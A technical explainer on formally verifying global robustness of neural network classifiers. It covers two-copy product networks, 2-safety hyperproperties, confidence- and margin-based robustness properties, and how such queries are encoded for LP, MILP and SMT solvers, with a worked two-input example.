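# Verifying the global robustness of neural networks by comparing two copies of the network in a constraint solver

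## What global robustness asks, and why it takes two copies of a network

A neural network classifier is globally robust if no two nearby inputs, anywhere in its input space, receive different classes. Trained networks often lack this property. A change to an image that is too slight for a person to notice can completely change the label a network gives it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that attackers can use such *adversarial inputs* in the physical world, which makes them a concern for vehicles steered by networks. Testing can find adversarial inputs, but it cannot show that there are none. Verification aims either to prove mathematically that no two nearby inputs receive different classes or to find a specific pair that does. One way to do this is to encode two copies of the network in a constraint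 solver, limit the distance between their inputs, and have the solver search for a pair of inputs for which the copies give different classes.

### Networks, logits and confidence

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, without loops. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and, in the hidden layers, applies a simple nonlinear function to every component. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay constant during verification. The nonlinear function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU has two *phases*: it is *active* when z is positive and *inactive* when z is negative. The function is linear within each phase, so if the phase of every ReLU is known, the whole network is a linear function of its input plus a constant,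 which is easy to reason about.

The last layer of a classifier returns one raw score for each class. These scores are the *logits*, and the network's class for an input is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits y_1, …, y_n into positive numbers that add up to one:

softmax(y)_i = e^(y_i) / (e^(y_1) + … + e^(y_n))

The largest of these numbers is the network's *confidence*. People often read it as a probability, but the formula doesn't ensure that it matches how often the network is right. With two classes, the softmax value of class 1 depends only on the difference between the logits and equals 1 / (1 + e^−(y_1 − y_2)), the sigmoid of y_1 − y_2. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses this form in its encoding. Exponentials are hard for most solvers to handle, and *Verification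 of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) avoids them by measuring certainty with the *margin*, the logit of one class minus the largest logit among the others.

A network small enough to work out by hand makes these definitions concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, a hidden layer of two ReLUs, and two classes, A and B, with logits

y_A = 4·ReLU(x1 − x2)

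y_B = 4·ReLU(x2 − x1)

The two ReLUs receive opposite numbers, so at most one is active. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z, the logit difference is y_A − y_B = 4(x1 − x2). The network therefore returns A when x1 is larger and B when x2 is larger.

The input (0.8, 0.3) has x1 − x2 = 0.5, so y_A = 2 and y_B = 0. The class is A, with confidence 1 / (1 + e^−2), about 0.88. For the input (0.45, 0.55), the difference is −0.1, so y_A = 0 and y_B = 0.4. The class is B, with confidence 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), about 0.60. On the line x1 = x2, both logits are zero, so the classes tie and the confidence is exactly 0.5. This line is the network's *decision boundary*. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) excludes ties by considering only confidences above 0.5.

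### Local robustness and what it leaves open

Whether two inputs are close together depends on how distance is measured. The l_1 distance between two inputs is the sum of the absolute differences of their components, the l_2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the l_∞ distance is the largest absolute difference in any one component. The l_p ball of radius ε around an input x is the set of all inputs within l_p distance ε of x. If x is an image, its l_∞ ball contains every image that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel value.

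A network f is *locally robust* at x if every input in the ball around x receives the same class as x:

for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

In this formula, x is a fixed input and only x′ varies. The small network is locally robust at (0.8, 0.3) for ε = 0.1 under the l_∞ norm. Inside the ball, x1 is at least 0.7 and x2 is at most 0.4, so x1 is always larger than x2 and the class remains A. At (0.45, 0.55), local robustness fails for the same ε because the ball contains (0.55, 0.45), which the network puts in class A.

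Most work on verifying networks has dealt with local robustness, where each proof covers only the ball around one input. A proof at (0.8, 0.3), for example, does not establish robustness at (0.45, 0.55). Katz and colleagues suggest sampling test points from a distribution that resembles the inputs expected in use, but they regard this as only a partial remedy, since the input space is infinite and the result need not carry over to unchecked points. They also note that someone has to choose an acceptable ε for each point. A point deep inside a class should tolerate a large change, while near a boundary even a tiny ε may be acceptable. In the small network, an input tolerates any l_∞ change below |x1 − x2| / 2, which is 0.25 at (0.8, 0.3) and 0.05 at (0.45, 0.55).

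Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen argue that local checks cannot establish global robustness for high-dimensional inputs, because no practical number of neighbourhoods can cover the input space. An l_∞ ball of radius 0.05 is a cube with sides of length 0.1, so covering the unit square takes at least 100 of them, and covering the space of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images takes at least 10^784. Even if a designer could name a finite set of relevant neighbourhoods, the time existing verifiers need for each one would still be an obstacle. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, describe local checks as covering the input space only sparsely, with no guarantee for inputs far from the known data, though a deployed network will very probably receive such inputs.

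### Why a single run cannot show a violation

Global robustness removes the fixed reference point. Over an input domain D, the plain version of the property reads

for all x, x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

No useful classifier satisfies the global definition as it stands, because some pairs of close inputs always lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Workable versions add a condition on confidence or change what counts as agreement. The global definition has only one more quantified variable than the local one, but that makes it a different kind of property.

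A *safety property* is a requirement that rules out some "bad thing" that an observer could recognise in a finite piece of one execution. Local robustness is a safety property because the class of the reference input x is known in advance, so one run of the network on x′ is enough to reveal a violation. Boetius and Leue explain that a single run is never enough for global robustness. Suppose the small network returns A with confidence 0.60 on (0.55, 0.45) and B on (0.45, 0.55). Neither run is wrong by itself, but together they violate global robustness because the inputs are only 0.1 apart in l_∞ distance and their classes differ.

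A more careful choice of single-run check would not help. Any such check amounts to a list of acceptable runs, where a run is an input paired with the class returned, and a network passes if all its runs are on the list. A classifier that returns A for every input is globally robust, so the list must contain every run (x, A). A classifier that always returns B is also globally robust, so the list must contain every run (x, B) too. With two classes, the list then contains every possible run, so every classifier passes, including those that switch class between neighbouring inputs.

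The general theory of such properties comes from computer security. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) started from policies such as noninterference, under which the commands of users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. Whether one execution is acceptable under that policy depends on the system's other executions. They called a requirement on a system's whole set of executions a *hyperproperty*, and used *k-safety* for hyperproperties whose violations can always be shown with at most k executions. Ordinary safety is 1-safety, while global robustness is a *2-safety property* because two runs are enough to show any violation.

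The small number matters because some hyperproperties can't be refuted by any finite set of observed executions. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit on a system's mean response time over all its executions. However slow the observed executions are, further fast ones could still bring the mean within the limit.

### Two copies and one search

Clarkson and Schneider proved that any k-safety property of a system can be turned into an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. The copies satisfy the ordinary property exactly when the original system satisfies the k-safety property. Researchers had already used this construction, called *self-composition*, to verify secure information flow by joining a program to a copy of itself with every variable renamed.

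For a neural network, this construction gives a *product network*, which takes a pair of inputs (x, x′) and returns the pair of outputs (f(x), f(x′)). It consists of two copies of the original network with the same weights and biases but separate variables, and no edges between the copies. Each run of the product network corresponds to a pair of runs of the original, and vice versa, so a statement about pairs of runs becomes a statement about single runs, which existing verifiers can handle. The product of the small network has four inputs, four ReLUs and four logits.

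What remains is the phrase "for all", which a solver cannot check by enumeration when the inputs are real numbers. The way round this is to negate the property and search for an exception:

find x, x′ in D with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and class(f(x)) ≠ class(f(x′))

If the solver finds values that meet every condition, it returns *sat*, and the values are a counterexample, a pair of nearby inputs that the network assigns to different classes. If it proves that no such values exist, it returns *unsat*, and the network is robust for that ε and domain. For the small network with ε = 0.1, the pair (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) is one possible *sat* answer. Katz and colleagues wrote queries of this form in 2017, with two copies of the network and a negated property, but their property limited the change in output scores and did not require equal classes.

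The second copy makes verification harder because it doubles the number of variables and ReLUs. Katz and colleagues identify the size of the domain as a further difficulty. In the local check at (0.8, 0.3), x1 − x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the first ReLU must be active and the second inactive, which leaves nothing nonlinear. In the global check, x1 − x2 ranges from −1 to 1, and each of the four ReLUs in the two copies could be active or inactive. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues reported that local verifiers could handle thousands of neurons, while the global verifiers that preceded their own tool, TwoSafe, could handle tens at most.

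### What the solvers do

A *linear programming* (LP) solver takes linear equations and inequalities over real variables and finds values that satisfy all of them, or reports that none exist. It can also find the values that maximize or minimize a linear expression. The classic method is the simplex algorithm. An LP can express the weights and biases of a network exactly, but not a ReLU whose phase is open, because linear constraints can't express a choice between two alternatives.

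The other two kinds of solver add that choice. *Mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP) restricts some variables to whole values, so a variable limited to 0 or 1 can represent the phase of a ReLU. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen build their verifier on this encoding. *Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) works on logical formulas whose basic statements belong to some mathematical theory, here linear arithmetic over the real numbers. One component of an SMT solver selects which basic statements to treat as true, another checks whether those statements can hold together, and the solver backtracks when they cannot. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) added the ReLU to this theory as a basic relation and extended the simplex algorithm to handle it. Marabou, the solver that Athavale and colleagues used in 2024, also has a variant of simplex at its core.

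The problem is hard for all of these methods. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of phases, and the product network has up to 2^(2n). Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance. How well a practical solver does depends on how many combinations it can rule out without checking them individually.

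A *sound* verifier never calls a false property true, so its proofs of robustness can be trusted. A *complete* verifier decides every instance, given enough time. Boetius and Leue use the terms slightly differently. For them, a sound verifier also never calls a true property false, and a complete one always terminates. Simplex is sound and complete for linear constraints, and Marabou is for networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU and max. Softmax is not piecewise linear, so in 2024 Athavale and colleagues had to approximate it and then prove that their robustness verdicts still hold for the real network.

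Many faster methods are sound but not complete. They replace the set of values that a network can produce with a larger set that is easier to compute. If even the larger set contains no violation, the network is safe. If it does, the violation may be *spurious*, meaning that it disappears when the two inputs go through the real network. In the small network, for example, each logit ranges from 0 to 4, so an analysis that tracks the two ranges separately has to allow for y_A = y_B = 4. No input produces that combination, because the two ReLUs are never active together.

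## Choosing a property that a useful classifier can satisfy

The plain property requires a network to assign the same class to every two inputs within ε of each other. Athavale and colleagues observed in 2024 that only degenerate networks, which map all inputs to a single label, can satisfy it. The proof is short, assumes nothing about the network itself, and shows what a workable property has to change.

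### Why the plain property fails

Let the input domain D be a box, so that each component of the input can take any value in some interval, whatever the other components are. Suppose that a classifier returns class A for an input a in D and some other class for an input b in D, at distance d from a. The straight line from a to b lies in the box and can be divided into N equal steps, where N is a whole number of at least d/ε. Each step then has length d/N, which is at most ε. Since the line starts in class A and ends outside it, at least one step has ends with different classes. Those two inputs are within ε of each other, which violates the property.

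The argument works for every positive ε, every norm, and any classifier, whether or not it is a neural network. If a classifier uses two classes, a solver can therefore only return *sat* for the plain property, and the user learns nothing about the quality of the network.

Repeatedly halving the line between a and b also finds a violating pair without a solver. Since a and b have different classes, the midpoint must differ in class from at least one of them, so at least one half of the line has ends in different classes. Each step runs the network once, on the midpoint, and keeps such a half, which cuts the distance in two. If a and b are 1 apart and ε = 0.01, six halvings leave a distance of about 0.016 and seven leave about 0.008, so seven are enough.

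For example, the small two-input network returns A when x1 is larger and B when x2 is larger. The inputs (1, 0) in class A and (0, 0.5) in class B are 1 apart in l_∞ distance. Halving the segment between them seven times gives (0.336, 0.332) in A and (0.328, 0.336) in B.

Each pixel of an 8-bit digital image is a whole number from 0 to 255, so most points on the straight line between two images are not images. Each step of the walk can instead move every pixel that has not reached its target value one grey level closer to it. Under the l_∞ norm, each step then has length one grey level, and the walk takes at most 255 steps. (Under the l_1 or l_2 norm, changing one pixel by one grey level at a time gives steps of the same length.) The plain property therefore fails when ε is at least one grey level. For any smaller ε, no two different images are within ε of each other, so every classifier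 trivially satisfies the property.

The walk succeeds because the first and last inputs must have the same class if each input along the way has the same class as the next. A workable property has to prevent that conclusion. It can use a looser kind of agreement that does not carry over from step to step, leave some pairs of inputs out of the comparison, or cut the path between the first and last inputs.

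### Limiting the change in the outputs

The limit that Katz and colleagues placed on changes in the scores in 2017 is an *(ε, δ) output property*. In the notation used here, it reads

for all x, x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies |y_i(x) − y_i(x′)| ≤ δ for every output i

Their paper swaps the two letters and calls the raw scores "confidence". They considered the property better suited to inputs on the boundary between two labels, because the scores of such inputs only have to be close to those of their neighbours. Over a walk of N steps, a score can change by as much as Nδ, so the class can change along the way without violating the property.

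Every ReLU network satisfies this property for some δ, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces that join without jumps, which limits how fast its outputs can change. A verifier therefore has to check the property for the particular ε and δ that the designer needs. Katz and colleagues wanted a large ε and a small δ but expected a larger ε to require a larger δ.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses this definition, stating it for a box-shaped domain and the l_∞ norm, one output at a time. The motivation comes from control, where a network that runs an adaptive cruise control system should not change its actions drastically when the surroundings change slightly. If the network outputs an acceleration, an engineer can choose δ in physical units, without reference to classes.

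Suppose the network puts x in class A. Within distance ε, the logit of A can fall by at most δ and the logit of any other class can rise by at most δ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2δ. If the margin at x is above 2δ, every input within ε of x is also in class A. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses the same worst-case reasoning, with a separate limit on how fast each logit can change.

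This rule can be too cautious, because the two logits may never move in opposite directions by the full δ at the same time. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) instead bounds the change in the difference between two logits. Let L be an upper bound on how fast y_A − y_B can change per unit of input distance. If y_A − y_B > εL at x, class B cannot overtake class A within distance ε of x. If this holds for every other class B, the network assigns class A to every input in that ball.

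The small network, whose winning logit is four times the gap between x1 and x2, shows how much the two rules can differ. With an l_∞ distance of ε = 0.05, each input component can shift by up to 0.05, so x1 − x2 can shift by up to 0.1 and each logit by up to 0.4. The smallest δ for which the output property holds is therefore 0.4, and the 2δ rule requires a margin above 0.8, or a confidence above 0.690. But the logit difference, 4(x1 − x2), also shifts by at most 0.4, because y_B starts to rise only once y_A has dropped to zero. A margin above 0.4, or a confidence above 0.599, is therefore enough to keep the class from changing.

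A value of δ means little for a classifier unless the margins are also given. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every logit and the smallest possible δ, but doesn't change the class of any input.

### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino and colleagues keep the requirement of equal classes but add a class, written ⊥, for inputs on which the classifier declines to answer. Their version of global robustness reads

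for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies class(x) = class(x′) or class(x) = ⊥ or class(x′) = ⊥

A walk from class A to class B can now pass through ⊥. The ⊥ zone only has to be wide enough that no step of length ε crosses it.

Leino and colleagues point out that, in operation, this is equivalent to adding a checker to an ordinary network and passing on the network's answer only if it is locally robust at the input for radius ε/2. Half the distance is enough to ensure that accepted inputs with different classes are more than ε apart. Suppose that x and x′ pass the check with different classes and are at most ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so it would need to have both classes, which is impossible. Therefore, x and x′ must be more than ε apart.

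A classifier that always abstains satisfies the definition, so a proof is of little use without reporting how often the network answers and how often it is right. Leino and colleagues rely on training, which rewards correct answers, to keep the ⊥ zone away from realistic data. Boetius and Leue see the definition as an advantage for some applications because it allows a network to be unstable on images of pure noise, which belong to no class, as long as it abstains on them.

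The separating zone is a drawback where classes overlap. For example, a satellite photograph can show both a highway and a pasture, so that either label is defensible. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) allows such classes to touch without a rejected zone between them. The classifier can return the set of k classes with the highest logits, and the guarantee is that this set stays the same throughout the ball around the input. *Relaxed top-K robustness* allows any k up to a chosen limit K. *Affinity robustness* also requires the set to fit inside a group of related classes that the designer specified beforehand.

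Leino and Fredrikson illustrate the gain with an artificial dataset of four overlapping classes in the plane. A network trained for strict separation had to reject some of the data, while one that could return two labels was as accurate as an ordinary network. In the overlapping regions, though, the guarantee only narrows the answer to a pair of classes.

### Comparing only inputs of the same category

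Another way to stop the walk is to cut the domain into pieces and compare inputs only within a piece. A *categorical* feature takes one of a few separate values, such as the purpose of a loan. According to Athavale and colleagues, the fairness verifiers CertiFair and Fairify partition the input space by such features. Applied to robustness, the partition gives

for all x, x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and cat(x) = cat(x′) implies class(x) = class(x′)

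where cat(x) stands for the categorical values of x. The idea has some appeal, because two applications for different kinds of loan are arguably not close to each other in any useful sense, however similar their other entries.

If the remaining features are continuous, however, the walk works again inside each piece. It holds the categorical values constant and moves through the box that the other features span. Any change of class violates the property, so the property holds only if the class depends on the categorical features alone. Athavale and colleagues make the same criticism, that the partition does not allow continuous inputs alone to lead to two classes, which robustness normally has to allow. They conclude that the two verifiers address only fairness. The partition changes nothing for images, because pixels have no categories and the whole pixel space is one piece.

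The partition can also hide real violations, because two inputs in different pieces are never compared, even if they differ in a single category and the network is highly confident about one of them. Athavale and colleagues' own definition gives each feature a separate tolerance and sets the distance between two categorical values to 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. A tolerance of 1 then allows a feature's category to change, while a smaller tolerance keeps it constant.

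### Requiring confidence in one input

Softmax confidence can mark out the boundary zone without an extra class. Near a decision boundary the leading logits are almost equal and confidence is usually low, so a property can leave such inputs out. Athavale and colleagues took this idea in 2024 from earlier work on rule-based security classifiers and applied it to neural networks:

for all x, x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ implies class(x) = class(x′)

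This confidence property is called *asymmetric* because the threshold τ applies to x but not to x′. Each pair occurs in both orders, so the requirement applies to a pair if either input has confidence above τ. The walk from A to B no longer produces a violation if the class changes between two inputs whose confidences are both at most τ.

The property amounts to local robustness at every input with confidence above τ. A user who sees an answer with confidence above τ therefore knows, without further checks, that the network gives every input within ε the same class.

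Translating confidence into margin makes it easier to find a given network's thresholds. With two classes, confidence exceeds τ exactly when the margin exceeds ln(τ / (1 − τ)). With more classes, a confidence above τ still implies a margin above that value, but a margin above that value no longer guarantees a confidence above τ. For example, a class that leads its only rival by ln 3 has confidence 0.75, but a class that leads each of two rivals by ln 3 has confidence 0.6. Putting the threshold on the margin therefore covers at least as many inputs and gives a stronger property. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for the smallest margin that guarantees robustness, which they call the minimal globally robust bound.

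In the small network, two inputs within l_∞ distance 0.05 of each other differ by at most 0.1 in x1 − x2. An input with |x1 − x2| above 0.1 therefore keeps its class under any allowed change. That condition corresponds to a margin above 0.4, so the asymmetric property holds for every τ from 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 0.599 upwards. It fails for smaller τ. For example, the inputs (0.545, 0.455) and (0.495, 0.505) are a counterexample for τ = 0.58, because the network puts the first in A with confidence 0.589 and the second in B with confidence 0.510.

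These thresholds depend on the scale of the logits, just as δ does. Doubling the weights in the last layer of the small network would leave every input's class unchanged but raise the threshold from 0.599 to 0.690. A lower threshold therefore does not by itself mean that one network is more robust than another. Raising τ makes the property easier to satisfy, but if τ is so high that no input reaches it, the proof is vacuous.

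### Requiring confidence in both inputs

By 2026 Athavale and colleagues, a partly different group of researchers, considered the asymmetric property too strict. Their example is a classifier for cats and dogs. It recognises a dog with 95% confidence, and after a change of a few pixels it returns "cat" with 60% confidence. The asymmetric property counts this as a violation for any τ below 0.95. If the operator rejects all answers below 80%, however, nobody acts on the answer "cat", and a warning can send the image to a person. The *symmetric* confidence property therefore requires agreement only when the network is confident about both inputs:

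for all x, x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ implies class(x) = class(x′)

This condition is equivalent to the abstain-class definition if the classifier returns ⊥ whenever its confidence is at most τ.

In the small network, a violation needs one input with x1 − x2 above some value t and another with x1 − x2 below −t. These two values of x1 − x2 differ by more than 2t, but they can differ by at most 0.1, so no violation exists once t reaches 0.05. The margin at t = 0.05 is 0.2, so the symmetric property holds for τ ≥ 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) ≈ 0.550. For τ = 0.54, it fails on the pair (0.5225, 0.4775) and (0.4775, 0.5225), which the network classifies as A and B, each with a confidence of 0.545. For τ between 0.550 and 0.599, only the symmetric one of the two properties holds.

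A lower threshold covers more inputs. The three rules compare as follows for the small network on the unit square at ε = 0.05.

| Rule | Margin above | Confidence above | Inputs not covered | What holds within ε of a covered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, δ) output property, 2δ rule | 0.8 | 0.690 | 36% | No input has a different class |
| Asymmetric confidence | 0.4 | 0.599 | 19% | No input has a different class |
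| Symmetric confidence | 0.2 | 0.550 | about 10% | No covered input has a different class |

Athavale and colleagues prove that a network with the asymmetric property for some τ also has the symmetric one for that τ and every higher value. To show that the converse fails, they use a network with one input x and the logits x and 0. It returns the first class when x is at least 0 and the second when x is negative. For τ = 0.75, the confident inputs are more than ln 3 ≈ 1.10 from zero, so confident inputs of different classes are at least 2.2 apart. The symmetric property therefore holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric property fails because x = 1.1 is confidently in the first class, while −0.4, which is 1.5 away, is in the second. For this ε, the symmetric property holds when τ is at least about 0.679, while the asymmetric one requires a τ of at least about 0.818.

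### What low-confidence changes of class can cost

The case for the symmetric property depends on how the system handles low-confidence answers. If the system acts on the leading class regardless of confidence, the 60% "cat" does harm, and a proof of the symmetric property does not rule it out.

Rejecting low-confidence answers does not remove every risk. Suppose the network classifies an image as "dog" with 60% confidence, so the operator would reject the answer and have a person look at the image. A small change to the image then produces "cat" with 95% confidence, and the system accepts it. For τ = 0.8, the symmetric property allows this pair because the network was not confident about the original. The asymmetric property rules it out because the altered image is a confident input with a neighbour in another class. An operator who fears that attackers will turn doubtful cases into confident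 mistakes has a reason to require the stricter, asymmetric property.

If the asymmetric property holds for ε, the network is locally robust for radius ε at every confident input. The midpoint argument about local robustness then shows that confident inputs of different classes in a box-shaped domain must be more than 2ε apart, so the symmetric property holds for 2ε with the same τ. The small network fits this exactly, since its symmetric threshold for ε = 0.1 is also 0.599. However, the symmetric property for 2ε does not imply the asymmetric property for ε. A network may have a pocket of class B deep inside a region that it confidently assigns to class A. If confidence inside the pocket stays at or below τ, the symmetric property can hold for any ε, even though a tiny change to a confident A input can change its class to B.

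Neither confidence property prevents an attacker from lowering the network's confidence. A small change to the input can push a confident answer below τ without changing its class, and a system that rejects answers below τ will then reject it. Where a rejection is harmful, as it may be in a vehicle that has to react at once, the designer needs to limit how far confidence can fall, for example through the (ε, δ) output property.

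Experiments give some support to the claim that the asymmetric property is too strict. TwoSafe, the tool that Athavale and colleagues built in 2026, proved the symmetric property but not the asymmetric one in several settings, with a limit of two hours per run. These include a particle-classification network at ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.8, an aircraft collision-avoidance network at ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.6, and a network that recognises human activities from sensor data at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.9. In all three, the asymmetric run reached the time limit without finding a counterexample. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that the property may be false there or that the tool may simply have failed to decide it. On the activity-recognition network at ε = 0.001, TwoSafe proved both properties at all five thresholds tried, from 0.6 to 0.99, and the asymmetric proofs were faster.

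## Writing the query: two copies, a distance limit and a class disagreement

To check a confidence property, the user asks the solver for a pair of inputs that violates it. Both inputs must lie in the domain and be at most ε apart, and the network must put them in different classes, with high confidence for the first input (the asymmetric property) or for both (the symmetric property). Each condition becomes a group of constraints.

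Some parts of the query have no exact linear form, so the user has to approximate them. If the approximation only adds input pairs, an *unsat* answer is still a proof, but a *sat* answer may be spurious. If it only removes pairs, any counterexample is still valid, but an *unsat* answer does not cover the removed pairs.

### Variables and constraints for the two copies

In their 2024 encoding, Athavale and colleagues give every neuron two variables, one for the value that enters it and one for the value that leaves it. A linear equation sets the first to the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus the bias, and a ReLU constraint connects the two. For the small two-input network, one copy reads

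z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1

h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)

y_A = 4·h1 and y_B = 4·h2

This makes eight variables, four linear equations and two ReLU constraints. The second copy repeats every line with the same weights and a prime on each variable, so the product network has sixteen variables, eight equations and four ReLUs. No constraint connects the copies yet, so the solver can still choose x and x′ independently.

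Marabou accepts the ReLU constraint as it stands. A MILP solver needs an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, then h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. When a = 0, the first and third constraints force h = 0. In the small network, every z lies between −1 and 1, so l = −1 and u = 1.

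The user rarely has to type these constraints. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) explain in *Marabou 2.0*, which describes the solver's second version, that a query can contain several networks, which Marabou reads from files, and any linear constraints on or between their variables. One of their example queries searches for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. It contains k copies of the network that steers the robot, constraints that make each state follow from the previous state and action, and an equation that makes the last state equal the first. A robustness query is simpler because it needs only two copies, and the outputs of one don't have to be connected to the inputs of the other. Marabou also tries to work out the layer structure from the constraints, and if it succeeds, it can use that structure to compute bounds on the neurons.

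### The distance limit

Under the l_∞ norm, the distance limit is already linear:

−ε ≤ x_i − x′_i ≤ ε for every component i

This distance limit takes two inequalities per component and no new variables, so a pair of 28 by 28 pixel images needs 1,568 inequalities. Some methods give each difference its own variable, which helps them compute tighter bounds. Both inputs must also satisfy the domain bounds, because x′ could otherwise leave the domain when x is near its edge.

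Athavale and colleagues allow a separate tolerance for each feature, which changes only the constants. For a categorical feature, a tolerance below 1 requires both copies to have the same value, and a tolerance of 1 removes the constraint. They encode a category as a group of inputs, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. In a query over real numbers, these inputs could also take fractional values, which no actual record has, so the user has to add constraints that rule them out or accept that some counterexamples may be spurious. Global fairness means that a sensitive attribute such as gender cannot change the class. To check it, they replace only the distance constraints, so that the sensitive attribute has to differ between the copies while the other features stay close.

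The l_1 norm adds up absolute values, which are not linear, but one auxiliary variable t_i per component is enough to express the limit exactly:

t_i ≥ x_i − x′_i, t_i ≥ x′_i − x_i, and t_1 + … + t_m ≤ ε

Here m is the number of input components. The first two inequalities make t_i at least |x_i − x′_i|, so the third keeps the l_1 distance within ε. Conversely, for any pair within distance ε, setting each t_i to |x_i − x′_i| satisfies all the constraints. This encoding doesn't require the solver to split into cases by whether x_i or x′_i is larger.

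The l_2 limit is quadratic:

(x_1 − x′_1)² + … + (x_m − x′_m)² ≤ ε²

Some MILP solvers, including Gurobi, accept convex quadratic constraints like this one, but purely linear solvers don't. Marabou accepts products of two variables, but Wu and colleagues show that its complete search procedure doesn't handle them. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) note in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that local robustness verifiers are similarly limited, since most work with l_∞ balls and only some with other norms.

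With a linear solver, the user can replace the l_2 limit with the l_∞ limit, keeping the same ε. No component can differ by more than the l_2 distance, so every pair within l_2 distance ε is also within l_∞ distance ε, and *unsat* still proves the l_2 property. But the l_∞ limit admits many more pairs. If all m components differ by ε, the l_2 distance is ε√m, which is 28ε for the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Even if each pixel's difference is drawn at random between −ε and ε, the typical l_2 distance is ε√(784/3), or about 16ε. A network could therefore be robust in the l_2 sense and still fail the l_∞ query.

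Adding an l_1 limit of ε√m rules out many of the pairs that the l_∞ limit allows but that are more than ε apart in l_2 distance. It keeps every pair within l_2 distance ε, since such pairs are always within l_1 distance ε√m. Together, the two limits allow at most 28 pixels to differ by the full ε, and they reduce the largest possible l_2 distance from 28ε to ε√28, about 5.3ε. To ensure that any counterexample is genuine, the user can shrink the l_∞ limit to ε/√m, since every pair within that limit is also within l_2 distance ε.

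### Different classes

Linear constraints can express that a particular class has the largest logit, but they cannot compute which class that is. The user therefore splits the search by class into several queries. The property holds if all of them return *unsat*, and fails if any returns a genuine counterexample.

One option is a query for each class i:

y_i ≥ y_j for every j, and max(y′_1, …, y′_n) > y′_i

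The first part places x in class i, and the second requires some other class to score higher than i at x′. Athavale and colleagues use this form with softmax outputs instead of logits, and write the second part as max(y′_1, …, y′_n) − y′_i ≠ 0. Since Marabou has no "not equal" constraint, they check "less than zero" and "greater than zero" separately. The "less than zero" constraint can never be satisfied, because a maximum is never smaller than one of its arguments.

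The alternative is a query for each ordered pair of different classes i and j:

y_i ≥ y_k for every k, and y′_j ≥ y′_k for every k

This form needs no max constraint, and everything apart from the network is linear. It requires one query for each ordered pair of classes, or n(n − 1) queries for n classes, so ten classes require 90. Athavale and colleagues use ordered pairs in their 2026 tool, TwoSafe. For the symmetric property, half the queries are redundant, because exchanging x and x′ turns a violation for (i, j) into one for (j, i), so 45 queries are enough for ten classes. The asymmetric property requires both orders, because only x has to be confident.

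A class disagreement requires one logit to be strictly larger than another, but LP solvers and Marabou accept only ≤, ≥ and =. Replacing > with ≥ keeps any proof of robustness valid but admits ties. Without a confidence condition, the solver could then return x = x′ = (0.5, 0.5) for the small network. The classes tie there, so the constraints allow class A in one copy and class B in the other.

A confidence condition on x removes this trivial answer, but in the asymmetric query x′ can still be tied between classes. For the small network at ε = 0.05, the asymmetric property holds for τ = 1 / (1 + e^−0.4). However, x = (0.55, 0.45) and x′ = (0.5, 0.5) still satisfy the query with ≥, where x has a confidence of exactly τ and x′ is a tie. Whether a tie counts as a change of class depends on the software, which often picks the first class in its list.

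The user can exclude ties by requiring y′_j ≥ y′_i + γ for a small positive γ, but an *unsat* result then doesn't rule out violations in which j leads i by less than γ. To prove the full property, it is safer to require only y′_j ≥ y′_i and check any tie afterwards. Ties are not a problem for the symmetric property with τ of at least 0.5, because two classes that share the largest logit can each have a confidence of at most 0.5.

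### Confidence as a lead in the logits

The link between confidence and margin follows from the softmax formula. Suppose that x is in class i with confidence above τ:

e^(y_i) / (e^(y_1) + … + e^(y_n)) > τ

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(y_i) and rearranging gives

the sum of e^(y_j − y_i) over all j ≠ i is less than (1 − τ)/τ

Every term in the sum is positive, so each one by itself must be below (1 − τ)/τ. Taking logarithms gives

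y_i − y_j > ln(τ / (1 − τ)) for every j ≠ i

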